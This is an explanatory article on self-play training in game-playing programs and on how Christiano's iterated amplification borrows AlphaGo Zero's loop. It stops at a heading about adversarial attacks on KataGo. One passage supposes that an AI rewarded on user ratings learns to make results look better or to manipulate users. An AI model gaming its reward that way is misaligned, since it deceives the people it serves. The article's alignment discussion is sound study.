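# Self-play training and the attempt of iterated amplification to make it safe

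## What are self-play and iterated amplification, and why are they compared?

Self-play is a method of training a computer program with a current or earlier copy of itself as its opponent, its partner or the source of its tasks. Programmers have used it since the 1950s, mostly for board games, and it has produced players far stronger than any human. Iterated amplification is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on questions that no person could answer or check alone, so that the systems still try to do what people want. The two are compared because the best-known self-play program, the Go player AlphaGo Zero, has a training loop much like the one Christiano proposes. In both, a slow process makes better decisions than the model can alone, and the model then learns to make those decisions quickly.

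### Reinforcement learning in a small game

Most self-play programs learn by reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic setting, in which a program observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the action was. Training changes the program so that it collects as much reward as possible.

Noughts and crosses can illustrate the reward function, the policy and the value function. The reward function is the rule that scores behaviour. It gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing until the game is over. The policy is the learned function that takes a board and returns a move, or a probability for each free square. The value function takes a board and estimates the average final reward from that position if both sides keep playing as they do now. Suppose X opens in a corner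 and O replies on an edge. The board looks undecided, but X can now force a win by its fourth move. A well-trained value function therefore returns something close to +1 for X. A well-trained policy for O avoids this position by replying in the centre.

The example also shows why this kind of learning is hard. O's first move lost the game, but the −1 comes only after X's fourth move and doesn't indicate which move caused the loss. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. A good value function largely solves it, because its estimate drops at the losing move.

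### From checkers to Go

A program learning a two-player game like this needs an opponent and a great many games. Self-play uses computer time to provide both.

Arthur Samuel of IBM made an early attempt at self-play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. This sum was an early value function, and the program could adjust its weights from experience. In one mode the program played both sides, which Samuel found especially good in the early stages of learning. Given the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, the program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than Samuel.

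Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term himself instead of letting the program learn it. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He regarded that sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. Programmers have set the goal in board-game self-play ever since, even though the program supplies the opponent.

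Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, put a neural network where Samuel had a weighted sum. His backgammon program TD-Gammon grew out of work he reported in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1991). The network chose the moves for both sides from the very first game, when its weights were random and so was its play. Tesauro trained it with a rule called TD(λ), which moves each estimate of the outcome towards the estimate that the network gives one move later:

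$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights, $Y_t$ is its estimate at move $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The sum spreads each correction back over earlier positions, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. This is the only step where the learning rule uses the actual result, since every earlier step adjusts the network toward its own next prediction.

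Tesauro's backgammon network, given only the raw board, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games of self-play. That made it about equal to his earlier program Neurogammon, which had trained on recorded expert games. The method had looked unpromising, even to Tesauro, because two random players need several hundred or even several thousand moves to finish a game that takes humans 50 or 60. TD-Gammon reached master-level play only after he added hand-crafted features to the input and, from version 2.0, a short search. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

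The AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used hand-crafted features and begun by studying thousands of human games. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, the new version started from random play and took only the black and white stones as input. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During self-play, a search improved on the network's choice of moves, and the network learned to predict what the search would choose. Silver and Hassabis credited the program's strength to a method no longer limited by human knowledge.

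### Alignment, and why safety alone is not enough

Go has a rule that determines who has won, but much of what people might want from a capable AI system has no such rule, and even humans can't reliably judge some of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a transit system. Nobody can reliably tell how good a plan is by looking at it, and waiting years to find out is far too slow for training. Developers then use something they can measure instead. If they reward a system for the satisfaction that users report, it may learn to make things look better than they are or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

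Christiano uses "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building powerful AI systems that are trying to do what their users want. Chi Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, gives the example of a user who wants a blue wall. An aligned system aims to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, but it may guess the wrong colour or paint badly and still be aligned. Alignment is therefore narrower than safety, since a well-meaning system can also do serious harm by mistake.

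Christiano's background is in machine learning. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast, recounted that he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. That background shows in his demand that a safe system be competitive, which means about as capable, and about as cheap to build and run, as the best unsafe alternative. He does not consider safety enough by itself because, as he has remarked, anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. If safe systems are not competitive, the people most willing to gamble will build the most powerful systems, and only an international agreement that binds all of them could prevent it.

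In its notes of a *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the research group AI Impacts reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more willing than Christiano to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of AI to prepare for. Christiano works on what he calls prosaic AI, meaning powerful AI that developers could build by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything substantially new about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance of general AI being built this way at more than 10 per cent. He thought that was ample reason to study prosaic AI, partly because researchers could start immediately on existing training methods. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a prosaic system and that building safe AI would first require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano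 replied that no argument for this impossibility was close to rigorous, and that a proof would be useful because the world would then know it had to rely on coordination.

Iterated amplification is his candidate for a method that is both aligned and competitive. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, giving each copy an easier part of the question. The model then learns to predict the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model.

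None of those three sentences includes a score. Expert iteration is the general name for a loop in which a slow procedure improves on a fast policy and the policy learns to imitate the result. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as closely related to expert iteration, "except that it uses no external reward function". In their method, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits up the questions and combines the answers.

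### How the comparison arose

In February 2017, before he compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero, Christiano was already listing it among the main lines of research that alignment needed. On 19 October, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, he published the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which called the program a "nice proof-of-concept" for a promising alignment strategy.

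The post compares the two systems part by part. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves, and a person using iterated amplification has a model that gives quick answers. AlphaGo Zero runs a search that uses the network many times before it chooses a move. The proposed system might likewise use its model many times before it answers a question, first to break the question into pieces and then to answer each piece. In both cases, the network or model trains on the output of this slower process. Each improvement in the network or model also improves the slower process, which then provides a better training target.

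Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Christiano argued that AlphaGo Zero suggests another way to specify what a system should become: choose a procedure that improves any policy a little, and apply it repeatedly until the policy approaches a fixed point, a state that the procedure no longer changes. If each improvement also preserved the policy's alignment, the result would be powerful and aligned. AlphaGo Zero does still rely on a reward, since its search aims at winning, but Christiano proposed keeping the loop and replacing the search. He wrote that using the search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, whereas letting a well-disposed policy "think longer" might.

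Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, repeated the comparison and helped explain it by describing the search as an amplification of the network and the network as a distillation of the search. She also explained why such a loop would be useful. Training a system to imitate people narrowly is comparatively safe but keeps it near human ability, while training it to pursue a broad objective can make it far more capable than people, but in a direction nobody chose. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without any human examples to copy. A method that could improve in the same way without a broad objective would avoid the tradeoff between safety and ability. Cotra noted that the analogy is limited because the Go search is a fixed, well-understood algorithm, while amplification is an interactive process directed by humans.

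Nguyen's account linked iterated amplification to self-play even more closely, describing the agenda as an attempt to create a safe and powerful version of a class of existing training methods, "so-called self-play methods". Nguyen wrote it in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published it a year later. Christiano reviewed part of the text, and Nguyen printed his comments next to the sentences he disputed, so readers can see unusually clearly what he does and does not claim.

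Christiano did not accept the description. "I wouldn't say that this is particularly related to self-play," he wrote in a comment that Nguyen reproduces. He wanted to compete with all of reinforcement learning and with deep learning more broadly, and he thought it plausible that the field would turn to deep imitation learning, in which a network learns by copying demonstrations. He suggested "a safe and powerful version of deep learning, including deep reinforcement learning" instead. Nguyen also credited the agenda with the argument that the loop could be very powerful, but Christiano said he had not added much there because other people had already covered it. He hoped that developers would use iterated amplification every time they trained a system with deep learning, and that the aligned systems would look basically the same as the unaligned ones they would have built anyway.

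Christiano's other correction is that expert iteration is independent of self-play, though the two are easy to confuse because AlphaGo Zero uses both. Self-play determines where the opponent comes from, while expert iteration determines where the training target comes from. The first version of TD-Gammon played against itself but had no search to imitate. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, applies the AlphaGo Zero loop to single-player games, where there is no opponent. Christiano thought it was a coincidence that AlphaGo Zero and the early work on expert iteration were both about board games. Iterated amplification is closer to MuZero in this respect, because the copies of the model used in training assist a person and don't compete with each other.

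Self-play is therefore the leading example of the baseline that a safe method has to match, but not the only one. It is the leading example because AlphaGo Zero's training loop closely resembles the one proposed for iterated amplification, and because that loop took AlphaGo Zero far beyond human play. A version of iterated amplification that matched AlphaGo Zero but fell well behind the best systems trained by imitation would still miss the standard that Christiano set.

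## How does a program learn from games against itself?

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of a game of Go. For every position, it records which moves its search favoured and which player went on to win. A neural network then learns to predict both. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the whole procedure.

### The network and the search

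The network's input is the current board, the seven positions before it and the colour of the player to move. Its policy output, written $p$, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. Its value output, $v$, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move, so 0 means an even game. At the start of training the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

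Before each move in training, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of playing straight from $p$. The search explores some lines of play much more deeply than others. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. For each branch it stores a prior probability $P$ (copied from the network's $p$), the number of visits $N$, and the average value $Q$ of the positions found beyond the branch. A search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree, adds a new position at the bottom, and updates the stored numbers on the way back up.

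On the way down, the simulation takes whichever move $a$ has the highest score in position $s$:

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The $Q$ term measures how well the move has turned out so far. The other term is a bonus, scaled by the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so the search relies mainly on the network's initial probabilities at first and on $Q$ later.

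In a position with only three moves, A, B and C, the network might assign priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If after ten simulations the moves have 6, 3 and 1 visits and average values of 0, 0.4 and −0.1, their scores with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ are about 0.27, 0.64 and 0.06. The next simulation goes to B because it has the highest score, although A has the highest prior.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The $p$ supplies the priors for the new branches. The search then includes $v$ in the average $Q$ of every branch the simulation followed, reversing its sign at alternate levels because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

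The name "Monte Carlo" is a little misleading here. Earlier Go programs, including the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, evaluated a position partly by playing quick, semi-random games from it to the end and counting the wins. AlphaGo Zero uses $v$ instead, except when a simulation reaches the end of a game and the rules of Go determine the value.

The search improves on $p$ because it evaluates the positions that follow each move. If A allows a strong reply, the positions after that reply have low values, which lower A's average. The search can correct a mistake only if $v$ is more accurate a few moves later than $p$ was at the start.

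After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$:

$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves of a training game, the temperature $\tau$ is 1 and the program picks each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25 per cent, into the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes tries a move to which the network gave a low prior.

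### One training update

When a game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. The program stores each position with its $\pi$ and its $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term moves the value towards the actual result. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term is regularisation, a small penalty on large weights that makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

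Return to the three moves with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the full search gives them 320, 1,120 and 160 visits, so that $\pi$ is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The cross-entropy is

$$-(0.2\ln 0.6+0.7\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.175$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If the network matched $\pi$ exactly, the figure would fall to about 0.802. It can't fall further, because $\pi$ spreads its probability over three moves. Training can therefore remove about 0.373 nats of error.

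The network turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each raw score is $p_a-\pi_a$. In the example, the slopes are 0.4, −0.4 and 0. An update moves the scores against these slopes. With a step size of 1, it changes the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.924. Real updates take much smaller steps and average over 2,048 positions at a time.

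Now suppose that $v$ was 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose. The value learns from the result, so its error is $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$ and the update lowers the estimate for this position. The update still raises the probability of B, because the policy learns from the search at this position, whoever wins the game.

The network has now learned to suggest B without searching, when previously it took 1,600 simulations to find that move. B may still not be the best move, since the search can be wrong. The network uses the same weights for every position, so the update also changes what it suggests in similar ones. The next search from this position will start with a higher prior on B and can use more of its simulations to explore what follows B. If the search ever returned exactly the probabilities it started from, the policy would have nothing more to learn from it, which is the fixed point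 that Christiano described.

This gives the policy much more guidance than the result alone, because the program searches at every move but each game has only one winner. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, in which Jang explains how to build AlphaGo from scratch with modern tools, presents this as the main contrast with simpler reinforcement learning, where the learner must work out which of its many actions earned the final reward. Silver and colleagues claimed only that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the raw network, so the episode's description goes too far in calling the search's suggestion "strictly better" at every move.

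DeepMind ran play, training and testing in parallel. The best player so far produced games in batches of 25,000, and the network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55 per cent. DeepMind used no human games in training, but it built in the rules, a scoring method, a network structure suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play.

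### Expert iteration as the general form

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently arrived at the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They named it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They called the fast policy the apprentice and the slow procedure, a tree search, the expert. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself to produce positions, and the expert works out what to do in them. A new apprentice is then trained to imitate the expert, and the search uses this apprentice to make the expert stronger.

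In ordinary imitation learning, the expert stays the same, so there is little reason to expect the apprentice to become much better than it. Anthony and colleagues began with this version. Their network learned to play about as well as the search it copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they put the network inside the search, the combination won 97 per cent of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. In later rounds, apprentices comfortably outplayed earlier experts without doing any searching.

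The speed of learning depends on how far the search improves on the apprentice and how much of that improvement the next apprentice learns. The training target affects how much it learns. One network was trained on the single move that the search chose, and another on the full visit shares. They failed to predict the search's move about equally often, in 47.0 and 47.7 per cent of positions, yet the one trained on visit shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, a lead that predicts winning about 57 per cent of games. Visit shares indicate when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so the network can be less accurate where errors matter little and more accurate where the choice is important.

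The final Hex player won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a program from a line of tournament winners, when each side had 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59.3 per cent when MoHex had ten times as many. A newer MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, but the team could not obtain it. They therefore described their player as competitive with the best programs and did not claim that it was better.

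The Hex search still played random games to the end and mixed their results with the network's value estimates. AlphaGo Zero's search did not use random games. Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero also used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

### How strong the players became

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights, with a larger network the second time. It then generalised the program into AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaZero to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

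| Player | Training time | Self-play games | Simulations per move in training | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 800 | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
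| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 800 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had hand-crafted features, so AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over it is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero did not need human help. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's neural-network chips, called TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

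DeepMind also measured how much of this strength came from the network and how much came from searching during play. With five seconds per move, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015.

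By imitating its own search over 40 days, the network had learned much of what the search found, but the same figures show that it was still far weaker when it played without searching. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full player, though that number is extrapolated from games among all the rated programs.

To test whether human games would have worked as well, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict moves from a collection of games between people. This network predicted 54.3 per cent of professional moves correctly, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught one, but the self-taught player still defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

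The training games also give some idea of the order in which skills appeared. After three hours, the program focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and claiming territory. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that are among the first things human players learn.

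AlphaZero showed that the method also worked for chess and shogi. These games can end in draws and lack Go's symmetry, so the developers trained the network to predict the expected result and stopped using rotated and reflected positions. They also dropped the 400-game test and let the latest version of the network generate all the games. Each game had its own network, but the settings were the same for all three except for the amount of exploration noise. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two.

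Those times are short because 5,000 TPUs were generating the games. The match results, at one minute per move, also reflect differences in hardware as well as software. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. The programs still searched very differently, with Stockfish examining about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, concentrated on the lines its network rated as promising.

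Silver and colleagues suggested that a neural network works well with MCTS because the search averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. A traditional chess engine instead assumes best play by both sides and passes a single position's score up to the root, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move.

### The loop without an opponent

AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to build its search tree. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which builds its tree without them. MuZero converts the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A learned function takes this state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The search runs entirely on such predictions. The hidden state does not have to resemble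 the board, as long as it leads to good predictions of policy, value and reward.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also played 57 Atari video games, which have a single player. The policy still learned from the visit shares of a search, this time with 50 simulations, but there was no winner to provide $z$. The value instead learned to predict a sum of points:

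$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

Here $u$ is the score gained at each step, $\gamma$ is a discount on later points, and $\nu$ is the search's estimate of the score to be gained after the next $n$ steps. As in TD-Gammon, the program learns partly from its own later estimates.

MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where human testers score 100 per cent. It beat the previous best program, R2D2, in 42 of them. R2D2, which learned without any search, already had a median of 1,921 per cent, so the improvement on the typical game was modest. MuZero trained for 12 hours, while R2D2 took five days.

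A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the search helped. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept MuZero's network design but trained it on the game Ms. Pac-Man with R2D2's learning rule instead of search targets. This version learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. With search restored, MuZero improved rapidly even when it ran only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions. These tests covered only one Atari game, but they show that the loop can improve a policy without an opponent, as Christiano argued when he separated expert iteration from self-play. The loop still needs a score, which every Atari game provides.

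After training, the Atari player needed search much less than AlphaGo Zero did. It played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy directly, and extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, though they also suggested that errors in the learned model might limit the gains from more search.

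### Exchanging training for search

A player can become stronger by training longer or by searching longer before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. A later version of the Hex program MoHex plays perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

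On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a player reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, until the search consisted of a single position. Jones had thought of search during play as needing much less computation than training, so it surprised him that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search deals with only one position, while training has to cover every position the player might meet. A developer who will use a player many times can therefore reduce total computation by training it longer, since the training happens only once.

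With the amount of search fixed, strength rose smoothly with training computation, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase. A player with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple game gives the same odds: each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. Jones wondered whether Hex players might be drawing on pools of strategies, but treated the matching odds as a coincidence until someone tested other games.

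Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, and results from small boards predicted those on larger ones well. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength also grew regularly with computation in Connect Four and Pentago, at similar rates in the two games. All of these games are small and have simple rules. The results make it plausible that self-play improves predictably elsewhere, but the exchange rate of 10 to 15 comes from one board size in one game.

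### The falling cost of training

Nearly all the computation in self-play goes into producing the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* calculates the amount of computation by multiplying the number of training steps, the new positions each step requires, the simulations per move and the computation needed to run the network once. It leaves out the training updates because they need so little in comparison.

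David Wu's Go program KataGo learned from self-play with much less computation. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftyfold reduction. Wu also gives a figure of 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's Go training, but the 34 hours on 5,000 chips reported in DeepMind's 2017 paper come to only about 19. Because of this discrepancy, and because TPUs and GPUs are different hardware, the comparison with ELF is more reliable.

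KataGo trained with less computation by varying the depth of its search. Training a value function takes many finished games, because each game provides only one result, while training a policy takes deep searches, because a shallow one rarely departs from what the network already suggests. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its moves, initially with 600 simulations, and used only those moves as training examples. It ran a fast search with 100 simulations on the rest, which finished games sooner.

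KataGo's network also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If a player lost because it misjudged one corner, the final result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction is wrong in that corner. This addresses the credit assignment problem from the noughts-and-crosses example. When Wu removed the ownership and score predictions from a two-day training run, reaching the same strength took about 1.65 times as long. Without the varied search depth, it took 1.37 times as long.

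Multiplying the effects of all the techniques Wu tested gives a saving of about nine times, well short of fifty. He thought this was an underestimate because several techniques were still becoming more effective when the short runs ended, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering. Part of the ninefold saving came from knowledge of Go, including input features that flag ladders. Without those features and the ownership and score predictions, the saving falls to about 3.6 times, which is a better guide to how much the techniques might save in another game.

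Researchers were still trying to reduce the computation self-play requires in 2026. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that KataGo's way of dividing up computation may not suit chess, where finishing more games may be worth less than searching more positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) argues that AlphaZero also wastes computation by starting every game from the empty board or opening position. An earlier method, Go-Exploit, starts some games from saved positions instead, and it learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. QZero, the Go program in Liu and Wang's *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), learns from stored self-play games without using search in training. It therefore uses self-play without expert iteration, whereas MuZero on Atari used expert iteration without self-play.

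More efficient training has not always reduced the total computation a project uses. KataGo's original run took 513 GPU-days, but its later, stronger networks had used more than 15,000 by the time *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) appeared. The attacks in that paper exposed weaknesses that self-play had not removed.

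## What does playing against oneself add, and where does it fail?

MuZero learned Atari games without an opponent, but playing against a copy of itself gives a learner an endless supply of games at the right level of difficulty. In some games, self-play also comes with a mathematical guarantee about how the trained player will do against unfamiliar opponents. That guarantee covers only some of the tasks people want to use self-play for, and even in Go, real programs fall short of it.

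### What the opponent contributes

Self-play gives a learner an evenly matched opponent at every stage of training. A copy of the learner wins about half the time, so the result usually depends on decisions that the learner can still improve. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and when every game is scored −1, it cannot tell its better moves from its worse ones. It learns equally little from an opponent who can barely play, because it wins whatever it does. Since the opponent improves whenever the learner does, self-play automatically produces what researchers call a curriculum, a series of tasks of rising difficulty.

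For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had to build a curriculum by hand. They trained a Go program from random weights to beat one opponent, KataGo, which at full strength would have won nearly every game. So they started the program against an early version from KataGo's training, moved it to a harder version each time its win rate passed a threshold, and at the end let KataGo search more deeply.

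A program that plays against itself always has an opponent, and the rules of Go determine a winner however badly both sides play. Even when two players move at random, the one that blunders slightly less wins slightly more often, and over many thousands of games the value function can learn from the difference. A cooperative task may not provide any difference to learn from at the start, because two incompetent partners can fail every time.

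### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Go is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average payoff when it follows strategy $x$ and its opponent follows $y$, where a strategy may include random choices. A pair of strategies $(x^*,y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stayed the same. The opponent's payoff is $-u$. If the opponent can't gain by abandoning $y^*$, then the first player can't lose by it:

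$$u(x^*,y)\;\ge\;u(x^*,y^*)=v\qquad\text{for every } y$$

Game theorists call $v$ the value of the game. If the players choose at random who moves first, $v$ is 0 and no opponent can beat $x^*$ on average. The inequality holds for every $y$, so this includes opponents unlike any the player met in training.

If self-play reaches a point where neither copy could do better against the other, the two copies are in equilibrium and the guarantee applies. But this requires that no improvement be possible, including any that the learner's search never tries. Researchers measure how far a player falls short by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond the value of the game. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ positions, but finding an opponent that beats a program gives a lower bound on it.

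The argument fails when the players have common interests. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must each keep left or keep right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and crash otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A driver trained among left-keepers will therefore crash into one trained among right-keepers, although each follows an equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who hurts a player by changing strategy must benefit from the change, and an equilibrium rules out any such change. On the road, a driver who switches sides hurts both drivers, and the equilibrium ensures only that neither has a reason to switch. The model copies in iterated amplification are also partners, so the guarantee does not cover them.

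The argument also fails with a third player, even if the payoffs still add up to zero, because one player's change of strategy can shift winnings between the other two. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) recovers a weaker guarantee for games that nearly split into separate two-player zero-sum contests.

### Cycling, and how to stop it

Even in a zero-sum game, a learner can keep beating its last opponent without approaching an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move at random with probability one third. Suppose a learner starts with rock and always switches to the move that beats its latest version. It moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, so the fourth version is identical to the first. Yet each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's test of each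 new network against the current best.

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which the learner plays the best answer to the average of all its opponent's past moves. In self-play, those are its own past moves. Suppose the learner starts with rock again and, when two moves do equally well, switches to the one it hasn't just played. Paper is the best answer to one rock, and it is still the best answer to one rock and one paper. After the second paper, scissors does as well as paper, so the learner switches to scissors and plays it three times. From then on it plays each move three times in turn.

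| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 96 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that the learner picks each move at random, in proportion to how often it has played that move so far. Those proportions approach one third each, and the most that any opponent can gain approaches zero. But the learner's latest move still cycles through the three options, and an opponent who knew it would win every game. Fictitious play is therefore safe only if the developer keeps the average strategy instead of the final version.

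Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their play. Developers often save old versions instead and draw training opponents from them. A new version then can't succeed just by exploiting its predecessor, because it also plays older versions that it may have lost the ability to beat.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a pool of players called a league. Its main players faced saved versions of the league's members, most often the ones they tended to lose to. DeepMind also trained "exploiters", some of which only had to find weaknesses in the current main players, even if they played poorly against everyone else. AlphaStar had first learned from recorded human games, so its strength can't be attributed to the league alone.

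It was unclear whether a game like Go needed such precautions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* recounts that Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games contain fewer of these cycles as skill increases. If so, a player that beat a superhuman program should easily beat an amateur.

### An amateur's opponent beats KataGo

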